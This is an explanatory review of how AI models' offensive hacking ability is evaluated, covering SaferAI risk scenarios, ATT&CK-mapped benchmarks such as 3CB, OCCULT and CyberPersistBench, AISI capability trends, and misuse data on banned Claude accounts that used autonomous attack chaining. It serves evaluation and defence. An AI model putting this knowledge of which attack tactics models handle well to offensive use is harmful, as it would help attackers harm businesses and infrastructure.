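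The researchers split a tactic into its techniques where AI might help more with one technique than another. If the attacker needs all of them, the tactic's chance of success is the product of the techniques' chances. If either of two independent techniques is enough and the attacker can try both, the chance is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). The researchers usually left tactics whole for the strongest attackers, because outsiders rarely know how such groups work and a detailed guess would add false precision.

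Murray and colleagues describe a typical victim in each scenario, down to its revenue or number of customers, but they leave its network unspecified and ask experts about each tactic as a whole. They rejected the more obvious approach of drawing a typical network for each kind of target and listing every route through it, because a single network can't show how AI's effect varies between networks, and there is little data about particular setups. Experts would also have had to estimate a huge number of probabilities. With the network unspecified, though, an expert judging the chance of getting into "a business with 75 to 250 employees" must average over many networks, and two experts may picture quite different ones.

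The researchers first estimated all four factors for a world without useful AI, using past attack rates, case studies and an expert's review. Then they needed a way to connect the factors to a model's abilities. After looking at about two dozen benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, they chose Cybench, which consists of CTF puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities that companies had paid outsiders to find. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked estimators what each factor would be if attackers had unrestricted access to a model that could solve everything up to a given task. (A SaferAI study from March 2025 had tried a simpler version of this.)

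Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the researchers had to approximate. The best BountyBench result they knew of came from an OpenAI system that had found five vulnerabilities, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47 in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones. The difficulty ladder makes the experts' job manageable, but it means they were judging a hypothetical model.

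### Chances or costs?

Rodriguez and colleagues measure how much AI cuts the cost of each phase, whereas SaferAI measures how much it raises the chance of success. Murray and colleagues prefer this because chances are easier to define and combine, while a single cost figure requires converting time, money and knowledge into the same unit. But Murray and colleagues consider the two methods complementary and concede that cost may give a simpler idea of uplift.

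According to RAND, state attackers reuse tools and access from earlier operations, so another attack costs them much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. The Google experts estimated the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, but their figures may be a poor guide to what a well-equipped state would pay.

But the chances of success are also hard to estimate. Attackers reveal little, mostly about their successes, and victims can report only the attacks they notice. Nobody has a good count of failed attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

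The two methods can also lead an evaluator to test different parts of an attack. In the Google survey, reconnaissance and weaponization together accounted for about 55% of the average attack's cost. SaferAI sometimes sets the success of the corresponding ATT&CK tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, at 100%, reasoning that an attack can't begin without them. Murray and colleagues expect AI to help with both, but with success already at 100%, any improvement has to be counted elsewhere, for example as more attempts or a better chance of getting in. An evaluator who used SaferAI's results to choose which tactics to test could easily overlook the phases that take attackers the most work.

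### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller business. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. A set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts first worked alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters and revised their figures.

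The experts' estimates were often far apart on quantities, such as the number of attackers, and closer on probabilities. Experts tended only weakly to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. In one estimate, an expert put a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked the starting figure.

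For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of a human panel to estimate AI's effect. The model played five security experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers also gave the simulated panel the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human panel's.

| | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
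|---|---|
| Probabilities | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% away |
| Quantities, such as attackers or damage | Up to 70% lower |
| Rise in total risk | Much smaller, in places by more than a factor of ten |
| Spread of opinion | Narrower |
| Effect of a more capable AI | Sometimes lower risk, although it could do everything the weaker one could |

The agreement on probabilities is encouraging, but total risk also depends on the quantities. The simulated experts' narrower spread isn't evidence of accuracy, since five characters played by one model are likely to share its mistakes. Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts may have underestimated total risk throughout. The nine volunteers may instead have overestimated it, and there are no observed losses to check either set of estimates against.

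To test whether a human reviewer would notice bad figures, Murray and colleagues sent one expert twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is good evidence that the expert read carefully, but weaker evidence that the expert could judge how AI will change crime, because there are no established figures to compare with.

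### What the estimates show

The researchers ran the nine scenarios with two levels of AI. One was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best models they considered solved about 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The other was a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the second level is probably the better guide to the present.

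With the AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. This is not an estimate of the share of attack types that AI makes worse, because the researchers had already removed scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference.

The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, where expected losses fell. They fell partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and partly because of the formula for the mean. For quantities, Murray and colleagues calculate the mean as (a + 4m + b) / 6, where m is the most likely value and a and b are the lowest and highest possible values. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates had. If an estimator keeps the same m but gives a lower b, the mean falls even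 if the estimator thinks AI has changed nothing.

This also makes the ransomware pair hard to interpret. The number of gangs attacking small companies rose with AI, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed, which counts against target uplift. For electricity companies, AI drew relatively more attackers to the large target than to the small one, but the number of successful attacks on the large target grew less. Comparing pairs was a sensible approach, but the results so far are inconclusive.

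The largest increase with the AI of October 2025 was in scenario 1, the amateur's phishing fraud. Otherwise, the results showed no clear tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, and attempts per attacker was never the most important.

In their summary, Murray and colleagues name Execution (running malicious code), Impact (disrupting or destroying systems) and Initial Access as the tactics in which AI gave the most uplift. Their detailed results add Lateral Movement (spreading through a network) and Privilege Escalation (gaining greater permissions on a machine). The tactics with the most uplift varied a lot between scenarios, and in some scenarios the chance of success at Initial Access went down.

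### Limits of the estimates

The phishing result has a particular weakness because neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, the manipulation of people. The researchers found no benchmark for it that met their requirements, so the estimators had to use results on puzzles and software flaws to judge how well a model would deceive an accounts department. AI may well help to write persuasive emails, as they concluded, but the test scores did little to support that.

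Murray and colleagues count only economic harm, in dollars. This lets them compare a fraud with a power cut, but it leaves out injuries, deaths and psychological harm, which matter most in the two electricity scenarios. An average yearly loss also describes rare disasters poorly. The researchers think their method probably underestimates risk where a few extreme events cause much of the damage, and recommend modeling those events separately.

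The formula also simplifies attacks. Each tactic either succeeds or fails, although a real intruder might steal only half the files, or get in but leave traces that make a later step harder. The model also doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers. If AI made ransomware twice as likely to work, more criminals would presumably use it, but estimators have to account for that themselves.

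Adding up the nine results doesn't give the total risk from AI hacking. The researchers had to narrow each scenario to make it precise enough to estimate, so each covers a smaller share of real attacks.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with comparisons and priorities. Some of the results may not support even that, because in two scenarios the shape of the estimators' ranges made expected losses fall further. Differences between scenarios therefore don't only reflect what the estimators thought AI would do.

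### What company frameworks and the EU ask for

The scenarios can be useful without the numbers, because they show which attackers and targets an evaluator has in mind. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies write detailed threat scenarios covering the attacker, the vulnerabilities and techniques used, the stages of the kill chain and the estimated impact. SaferAI's format is similar, but the Forum usually suggests starting with the most severe outcomes, which companies can identify from disasters such as NotPetya or from expert surveys and workshops. SaferAI prefers attacks that have been common in the past, so its selection is more ordinary. None of its nine scenarios involves an attack that spreads uncontrollably from victim to victim, as NotPetya did.

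Companies mostly don't use such scenarios to set their limits. The Frontier Model Forum lists the thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026. Five defined them by capability, and only Meta by outcome. One of Meta's thresholds was the automated takeover, from start to finish, of a well-protected corporate network, which at least specifies a target and a result. Google DeepMind's referred to "additional expected harm at severe scale", without a figure. The Forum accepts that thresholds based on risk would be the most direct, but considers them hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain, and SaferAI's results tend to support that judgment.

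SaferAI's scenarios also differ from company frameworks in their choice of attacker. According to the Frontier Model Forum, company frameworks concentrate on help for people with little skill and on attacks that AI carries out alone. They generally don't discuss highly skilled and well-funded groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. (Microsoft's highest threshold is an exception.) Three of SaferAI's nine scenarios concern such groups. SaferAI's estimates for these three are among its least certain, but a company that tests only for help to novices won't learn anything about such groups.

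European rules push companies further toward SaferAI's approach. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Companies that sign it commit to developing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. They must then test the model, carry out risk modeling, estimate the risk, and decide whether it is acceptable. Offensive hacking is one of four risks the Code treats as systemic, and Murray and colleagues designed their method with all four in mind.

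The commitment doesn't fix the number of scenarios or how a company should choose them, so two companies could both comply with very different sets. Those sets will probably be small because scenarios take so much work. Murray and colleagues found that a single scenario could take up to a month of part-time work from experts who understood both AI and security, and they had trouble finding enough of these experts for even one scenario.

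## Covering the catalogue of attack techniques

A short test takes far less work than one of SaferAI's scenarios. An evaluator can write small tasks for many techniques across a catalogue such as ATT&CK instead of spending a month on one attack.

The best reason to match tests to a catalogue of attack techniques is that it shows which techniques have not been tested. These gaps are hard to see in a list of 50 hacking puzzles, but once the evaluator has matched each puzzle to a technique, anyone can see which techniques have no puzzle and ask why they were left out. Different teams can also compare their tests, because they all use the catalogue's headings.

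A catalogue also makes the choice depend less on which attacks happened to be recorded. Each technique in ATT&CK counts once, whether attackers have used it in one known case or a thousand, so no famous attack can dominate the selection the way SolarWinds dominated Google's cost figures. The catalogue will still be missing methods that nobody has reported.

### Four classes of attack in 1998

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried a simple version of this in 1998 and 1999, when it compared programs that detect intrusions. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded the work. For the 1998 round, the laboratory mixed about 300 attacks from four classes into ten weeks of artificial network traffic. There were 114 attacks in which an ordinary user gained full control of a machine, 99 denial-of-service attacks, 64 probes for weaknesses, and 34 attacks in which an outsider gained a user's access.

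McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) called this mix "surely unrealistic". Probes were by far the most commonly reported attacks but made up only about a fifth of the sample. A detector's overall score therefore depended on proportions that did not reflect real networks. The Lincoln researchers played down the overall score, but, according to McHugh, DARPA clearly wanted a single number for comparing systems.

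McHugh also objected to the classes, which grouped attacks by what the attacker wanted. One denial-of-service attack may crash a machine and another may slow down a whole network. The two have almost nothing in common that a detector could measure, so catching one is poor evidence that it would catch the other. McHugh suggested that grouping attacks by the damage they could do might have suited DARPA better.

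An evaluator can avoid the first problem by reporting each class separately, but this doesn't avoid the second. ATT&CK's tactics also group techniques by the attacker's goal, and two techniques under the same tactic may require very different skills.

### 3CB: at least one challenge per tactic

The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) tests AI models with 15 challenges meant to cover all 14 tactics in the April 2024 version of ATT&CK. That version also listed 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques. In each challenge, the model types commands into a simulated terminal and looks for a flag. The designers wrote new challenges so that models couldn't have memorized the solutions, and kept the four hardest private.

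They tested 14 models in 80 configurations, with at least ten attempts per challenge in each. They counted a model as capable if it succeeded once, since a determined attacker would also keep trying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall, and GPT-4o completed one of the hardest challenges, while the smaller open models failed most of them. All of these models are now long out of date. The results also depended on details unrelated to hacking. GPT-4o's success rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in XML than in JSON, another standard text format.

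The benchmark's 15 challenges include 13 of the catalogue's 14 tactics (93%), but they can test at most about 7% of its techniques, or about 2% of the 637 techniques and sub-techniques combined. The designers acknowledge this and invite others to extend the set.

The missing tactic is Resource Development, in which attackers prepare tools and accounts before an attack. Even this gap is debatable, because a challenge about signing a program appears under Defense Evasion in the list but has the number of an ATT&CK technique under Resource Development in the results section.

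### OCCULT: questions, data and simulated networks

MITRE has built tests around its own catalogue. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for designing tests of offensive hacking, and presents three trial benchmarks. An earlier presentation, *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024), explains that each test should specify the hacking ability it measures, how much reasoning the model needs, and how a person would use the model, for example only to answer an attacker's questions or to help run the operation.

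The first benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions written by an expert in imitating attackers. The questions follow a scenario, and the software changes details such as names each time so that a model can't rely on memorized answers. One scenario covers all 14 tactics in ATT&CK and 46 of its entries.

The second tests data analysis. The model gets made-up records of the users and computers in a Windows network and has to find, for example, every group with valuable privileges. The evaluators compare its answers with those of BloodHound, a tool for mapping such networks. In the third, the model acts as the attacker in a simulator called CyberLayer, which offers more than 60 actions based on real tools. One task was to spread from one machine to another, and the evaluators counted how many actions each model needed over 15 runs.

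In the 2024 results for the question scenario, models answered 70% correctly. They did well on gathering information about a victim's network and badly on guessing passwords. By February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was scoring over 90% on the multiple-choice tests. Kouremetis and colleagues also found that newer Llama and Mixtral models did much better in the simulator than older ones.

Covering every tactic is easiest in the least realistic kind of test. A single set of questions covers all 14, while 3CB's hands-on challenges arguably don't. The simulator is closer to a real attack than the questions are, but it still limits the model to a fixed list of actions and leaves out much of what happens inside a computer. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of test it comes from.

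### What six benchmarks cover

Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues at KU Leuven and Belgium's Royal Military Academy compared six benchmarks by attack tactic in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*. They chose benchmarks that were fairly advanced and well documented. They used the creators' descriptions of what the tasks tested for five of the benchmarks, and classified the sixth, MHBench, themselves.

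NYU-CTF-Bench and AI-Pentest-Benchmark consist of challenges in the style of hacking competitions. AutoAttacker and GoAD use small networks, and MHBench has ten networks of 25 to 50 machines each. The figures below are the percentage of each benchmark's tasks that fall under each tactic, not the share of the catalogue that the benchmark covers. In 3CB, for example, 7% is a single challenge.

| Tactic | AI-Pentest | NYU-CTF | 3CB | GoAD | AutoAttacker | MHBench | Average |
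|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 47 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| Resource Development | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Initial Access | 21 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 17 | 6 | 10 |
| Execution | 9 | 19 | 7 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Persistence (keeping access) | 0 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Privilege Escalation | 15 | 12 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 21 | 12 |
| Defense Evasion | 0 | 23 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 8 |
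| Credential Access (stealing logins) | 7 | 16 | 7 | 40 | 11 | 7 | 15 |
| Discovery (exploring the network) | 0 | 6 | 7 | 40 | 6 | 21 | 13 |
| Lateral Movement | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Collection (gathering data) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Command and Control | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Exfiltration (sending data out) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Impact | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

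Credential Access is the only tactic that all six benchmarks test. Four of the six have no tasks on Resource Development, Command and Control, or Exfiltration. Coverage also varies widely between benchmarks. Nearly half of AI-Pentest-Benchmark is reconnaissance, which NYU-CTF-Bench doesn't test, and 80% of GoAD falls under two tactics.

Missotten and colleagues are most concerned about what attackers do after breaking in. They group three tactics as "initial compromise" (Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access) and four as "post-compromise" (Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Collection).

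| Benchmark | Initial compromise (%) | Post-compromise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Pentest | 69 | 15 |
| NYU-CTF | 7 | 25 |
| 3CB | 13 | 33 |
| GoAD | 10 | 10 |
| AutoAttacker | 28 | 28 |
| MHBench | 17 | 42 |

Missotten and colleagues conclude that post-compromise tactics get too little attention. The table alone doesn't show this, since only one benchmark has more tasks on the other group of tactics than on post-compromise. The scores also depend on how the tactics are grouped. GoAD scores just 10% for post-compromise because tactics such as Credential Access and Discovery belong to neither group. Yet Missotten and colleagues describe it as suited to testing what attackers do after getting in.

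Their conclusion rests more on evidence about how attackers spend their time. They cite an estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their operational time on lateral movement, which comes from a security company's 2016 white paper that is no longer online at its original address. In Google's survey, the final phase of the kill chain, where the model's inventors placed lateral movement, averaged less than 18% of an attack's cost. The two figures measure different things, but they differ so much that 80% is an unreliable basis for deciding how many tests to write. The weaker claim that lateral movement deserves a larger share of tasks than the benchmarks give it is much easier to accept, since two benchmarks give it none and the others give it at most 11%.

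### Attempts to fill the gaps

By early 2026, the leading attack and defense benchmarks still didn't cover the full course of an attack, according to a review in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. The paper recommends building new benchmarks from ATT&CK and the kill chain, using real attacks to work out realistic tasks for each step.

Some researchers have since built tests for particular tactics. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a simulated company network for testing lateral movement, with partial credit for models that get part of the way. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 203 tasks on persistence alone, covering 46 families of methods. In each task, the model starts with limited access to a machine that an attacker has already broken into. It must set up access that survives events such as a restart, without disrupting the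 machine's normal work.

Evidence about real misuse suggests another gap to fill. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matches the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking to ATT&CK techniques. The most common technique was developing capabilities, mostly malware, which 69% of the accounts used Claude to do. ATT&CK files this technique under Resource Development, the tactic with the fewest tasks in the six benchmarks.

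This fits weaponization's large share of costs in Google's survey. Benchmarks may test the ability to write attack code more than their labels suggest, because a model often has to write it to solve a puzzle filed under another tactic. Still, Resource Development is a good place to start when using the mapping to look for blind spots, although Missotten and colleagues emphasize other areas.

### Covered doesn't mean well tested

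A tactic or technique counts as covered once it has a task, however easy. 3CB's challenge for Initial Access involves phishing, but the target opens every emailed link, so the model has to handle the technical side without persuading anyone. Success is therefore weak evidence that the model could fool a cautious employee.

Adding more tasks for a technique doesn't show how difficult the technique is. *CRAKEN* (2025) reports several AI agents' results on NYU-CTF-Bench by technique. The best result was 7 of 36 challenges for attacking software that users run, 3 of 24 for hijacking a program's flow of instructions, and 5 of 16 for finding poorly protected passwords. A coverage chart would mark all three techniques as tested.

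Marking persistence as covered in a single table cell can hide large differences in how many tasks test it and under what conditions. 3CB has one persistence challenge, in which the model adds a login key to a machine and uses it. Chen and colleagues gave five models three attempts at each of 203 persistence tasks and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. When all the models ran on the same basic software, their success rates ranged from 27.6% to 42.4%. On a subset of 128 tasks with security controls switched on, the rates fell to between 5.5% and 13.3%.

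Even for one model, the success rate depended on how strictly the evaluators defined success. GPT-5.6 Sol produced valid files for lasting access in 74.9% of tasks, but it got the operating system to accept them in only 56.2%. Its access survived every disruption in 44.8%, and in 42.4% it also left the machine working properly. An evaluator who checked only the files would have made the model look much more dangerous. Scoring the stages separately, as Chen and colleagues did, answers the objection about difficulty well, but the approach was attractive because it took little work, and building 203 tasks for each tactic would take a lot.

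### Weighting techniques by how often attackers use them

Treating every technique as equal repeats the mistake that McHugh criticized. An obvious remedy is to give more weight to common techniques.

*Autonomous Adversaries*, by Fetterman at the software company Splunk, compares five years of data on how often attackers used each technique with the results of a test called YACAE. YACAE's developers asked three models for help with attack techniques on Windows, macOS and Linux, five times each, and checked whether the instructions were accurate. The models were right about 45% of the time overall, but scored 80% to 100% on many of the most common techniques.

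Fetterman presents the two kinds of figures side by side but does not combine them. Combining them for five of his examples shows how much the weights can matter.

| Technique | Frequency in attacks, 2020–2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Windows) | GPT-4o (Windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving tools onto a victim's machine | 20.75% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting logs | 15.4% | 80% | 0% |
| Listing local accounts | 11.25% | 100% | 100% |
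| Examining logs | 9% | 40% | 60% |
| Finding passwords in files | 5.8% | 20% | 80% |
| Plain average | | 68% | 68% |
| Average weighted by frequency | | 79% | 68% |

The two models tie if every technique counts equally, but Claude leads by 11 points if common techniques get more weight. Five hand-picked techniques are far too few to show which model was more useful to attackers. Fetterman also notes that many techniques still had no test, so they have no scores to weight.

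It is also hard to choose which frequency data to use. Splunk's data cover attacks in general, whereas Guru and colleagues counted what attackers used AI for. Some techniques common in ordinary attacks, such as exploiting Windows network accounts and manipulating cloud systems, were notably less common in Guru and colleagues' data. Anthropic's figures are more relevant to the question about AI, but they cover only people who used Claude, were caught, and left enough detail to classify.

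Weighting by frequency can also hide the most dangerous activity. Lateral Movement made up only 0.7% of the 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues classified, so it would hardly affect a frequency-weighted score. Yet the 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Lateral Movement predicted high risk better than any other technique. This may be partly circular, because Anthropic's risk score gives activities like lateral movement a high weight. Still, an evaluator who cares about severe harm would need to weight by severity, in line with McHugh's suggestion.

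### Techniques in combination

A real attacker has to combine techniques. A model might find a password early in an attack but fail to use it many steps later, either because it didn't retain the password or because it didn't identify it as relevant. Separate tests of finding passwords and moving through a network would miss this failure.

Testing every combination is out of the question. ATT&CK's 227 techniques for ordinary organizations make 25,651 possible pairs before one even considers the order.

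Anthropic's data suggest that how attackers combine techniques can matter more than how many they use. The highest-risk attacker that Guru and colleagues studied ran an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. This attacker used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, compared with a median of 16 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used even more. The attacker stood out for using software that let Claude choose and carry out one step after another with little human help. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly correlated with risk (0.27).

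ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of automatic chaining, so a test set could cover the whole catalogue and still leave it out. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to extend the catalogue. A new entry would at least make it clear when a test set omits chaining, but evaluators would still have to decide which chains to test.

Missotten and colleagues accept most of these objections. They don't want benchmarks to cover all tactics equally, and they warn that a benchmark with good coverage can still be poor, because its tasks may be too simple and the mapping doesn't record how tasks depend on one another. They defend mapping as the minimum needed to compare benchmarks, and recommend that tests of one tactic lead on to others. For instance, a model that secures lasting access to a machine should then be able to attempt another tactic.

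## Testing separate skills with puzzles and known vulnerabilities

Short tasks that each test one skill are easier to build than tests that run through several tactics, and failing one doesn't stop the model from attempting the rest. An evaluator can set up a single puzzle or flawed program, let a model try it ten times, and have a script check whether it succeeded. Another laboratory can run the same task on a later model and compare the scores, because no expert has to judge the result. People have often attempted the same problems, and the time they took is a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any model.

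Failure on short tasks is also evidence about attacks that nobody has tested. If an attack needs several skills, it can't succeed more often than the model succeeds at the weakest of them:

P(attack) ≤ min(P(s₁), P(s₂), …, P(sₙ))

Here P(s₁) is the chance that the model completes the first step, and so on. If a model produces a working exploit only 2% of the time, an attack that depends on an exploit and allows one try will fail at least 98% of the time, however good the model is at everything else. Success on these tests is weaker evidence than failure, because a model with perfect scores on every tested skill may still lack one that the evaluator left out, or fail to combine the skills it has.

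The argument from failure works only if the evaluator has tried hard to get the model to succeed. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *CyberGym* that GPT-5 solved 7.7% of their tasks with extended reasoning off and 22.0% with it on. An evaluator who tested only with reasoning off would have mistaken the effect of that setting for a limit of the model. The attack must also need the tested skill, and need it from the model rather than from a person working with it.

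### Where the problems come from

Cybench, the set of puzzles that SaferAI used for its estimates, comes from Stanford University. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took 40 problems from four professional-level hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They looked for recent problems that reflected real hacking skills and varied widely in difficulty. The problems cover six categories common in competitions: cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous. The researchers also wrote a solution script for every problem, so a model can't fail merely because the task is broken.

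Cybench ranked its problems by how long the fastest human team took, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The ranking was a good guide to which problems were hard for models. Without hints, the models of 2024 solved no problem that took the fastest team more than 11 minutes, but most attempts at the quicker problems succeeded. A typical professional would probably need longer than these times, since they come from the best team in a competition.

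*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the other set that SaferAI used, contains real flaws instead of puzzles. Its 40 flaws come from 25 open-source systems, cover nine of the ten categories in a standard list of security risks, and earned their finders between $10 and $30,485 each. The researchers took payment as a sign that the organization that paid considered the flaw real and important, although $10 is a weak sign of importance.

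BountyBench sets three tasks for each flaw: finding it without being told about it, exploiting it with the details provided, and repairing it. OpenAI's o3 model, running in the company's coding tool, succeeded at 12.5% of the finding tasks, 47.5% of the exploiting tasks and 90% of the repair tasks. A BountyBench score therefore means little without the name of the task. Finding the flaw, where o3 did worst, is the task closest to an attacker's search for a zero-day.

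*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest rule for choosing vulnerabilities. The researchers started with those that the US government's public database listed between May 1 and June 14, 2024. They kept critical flaws in free, open-source web applications, and dropped any that they couldn't reproduce or that worked only on one platform, such as Windows. This left 40, each of which took 5 to 24 hours of work to set up. Twelve are in content-management systems such as WordPress and seven are in AI applications, though a different six-week period might have produced a different mix.

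CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects. Wang and colleagues took them from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds random inputs to open-source programs to find inputs that crash them. The model gets the old code and a description of the flaw, and has to write a test that shows the flaw exists. A script counts the attempt as a success if the test crashes the old version but not the repaired one. The set could grow far beyond 40 because software could do most of the sorting and checking.

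| Set | Problems it samples | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Professional-level competition problems, 2022–2024 | 40 |
| BountyBench | Publicly reported flaws that open-source projects paid for, mostly from 2024–2025 | 40 flaws, 120 tasks |
| CVE-Bench | Critical flaws in open-source web applications, from six weeks of 2024 | 40 |
| CyberGym | Memory errors that automated testing found in open-source C and C++ programs, 2017–2025 | 1,507 |

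A test with more tasks gives a more precise score. If the tasks were drawn at random and a model solved half of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 percentage points with 40 tasks and 2.5 points with 1,507. CyberGym's true margin is somewhat wider, because flaws from the same project tend to resemble each other. But this precision applies only to the kinds of problems the test includes. CyberGym relies on crashes to detect flaws, so it contains none that leave a program running normally while it shows data to the wrong person. Wang and colleagues defend their narrower scope by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that memory errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to test for memory errors, but it has little relevance to the small businesses in SaferAI's scenarios, whose attackers often start with a stolen password.

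The three sets of real flaws are also biased toward open-source software, because researchers need the code to rebuild the target. All three consist of flaws that somebody found and reported, whether or not any criminal ever used them, so they are more representative of known vulnerabilities than of attacks.

### The UK institute's tiers and time estimates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 96 short tasks. It groups them by how much experience a person would typically need. For comparisons with older models it uses 70 of them, which divide as follows, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

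| Tier | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The tiers make results easy to explain to officials. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each task tests a skill in isolation, however, so this doesn't mean the model could do 73% of an expert's job. The 70-task version also has only eight expert tasks, so each one is worth 12.5 percentage points of the tier's score.

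AISI's second measure is based on how long a human expert would need for each task. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. This figure isn't comparable with Cybench's 11 minutes, which came from the fastest of many competing teams.

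AISI gives more weight to the trend than to any one model's figure. In November 2025 it estimated that the task length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies the task length by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

It is hard to say how much better, because the suite had too few difficult tasks. Its longest task takes a person about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them. Few people had attempted those six, so the estimates of how long they take a person are also uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns against taking any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

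The direction of the trend is more certain than its exact speed. The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of the earlier models is left out. AISI also cites METR, a non-profit that measures AI progress on software engineering with different tasks. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

### Combining tests: the assessment of Kimi K3

Governments often want one figure for a model's hacking ability, although models have taken different tests. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) describes a way of combining scores inspired by item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The method gives each task a difficulty and each model an ability. In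 its simplest form,

odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. Solving a hard task therefore counts for more than solving an easy one, and evaluators can place a model on the scale even if it attempted only some of the tasks.

The method works best if hacking is roughly one ability, so that a model's results in one area predict its results in others. Kimi K3's "overall" figure relied heavily on that assumption. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a few tests, and the figure came from only one, ExploitBench, which consists of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The other models' figures came from more tasks in more areas. CAISI gave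 Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, which allows for the small number of tasks but not for the possibility that the model is unusually weak or strong at this one skill.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The test gives partial credit for progress toward an exploit, and the gap is wider without it. The best models ran code of their own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial credit because it never achieved this outcome.

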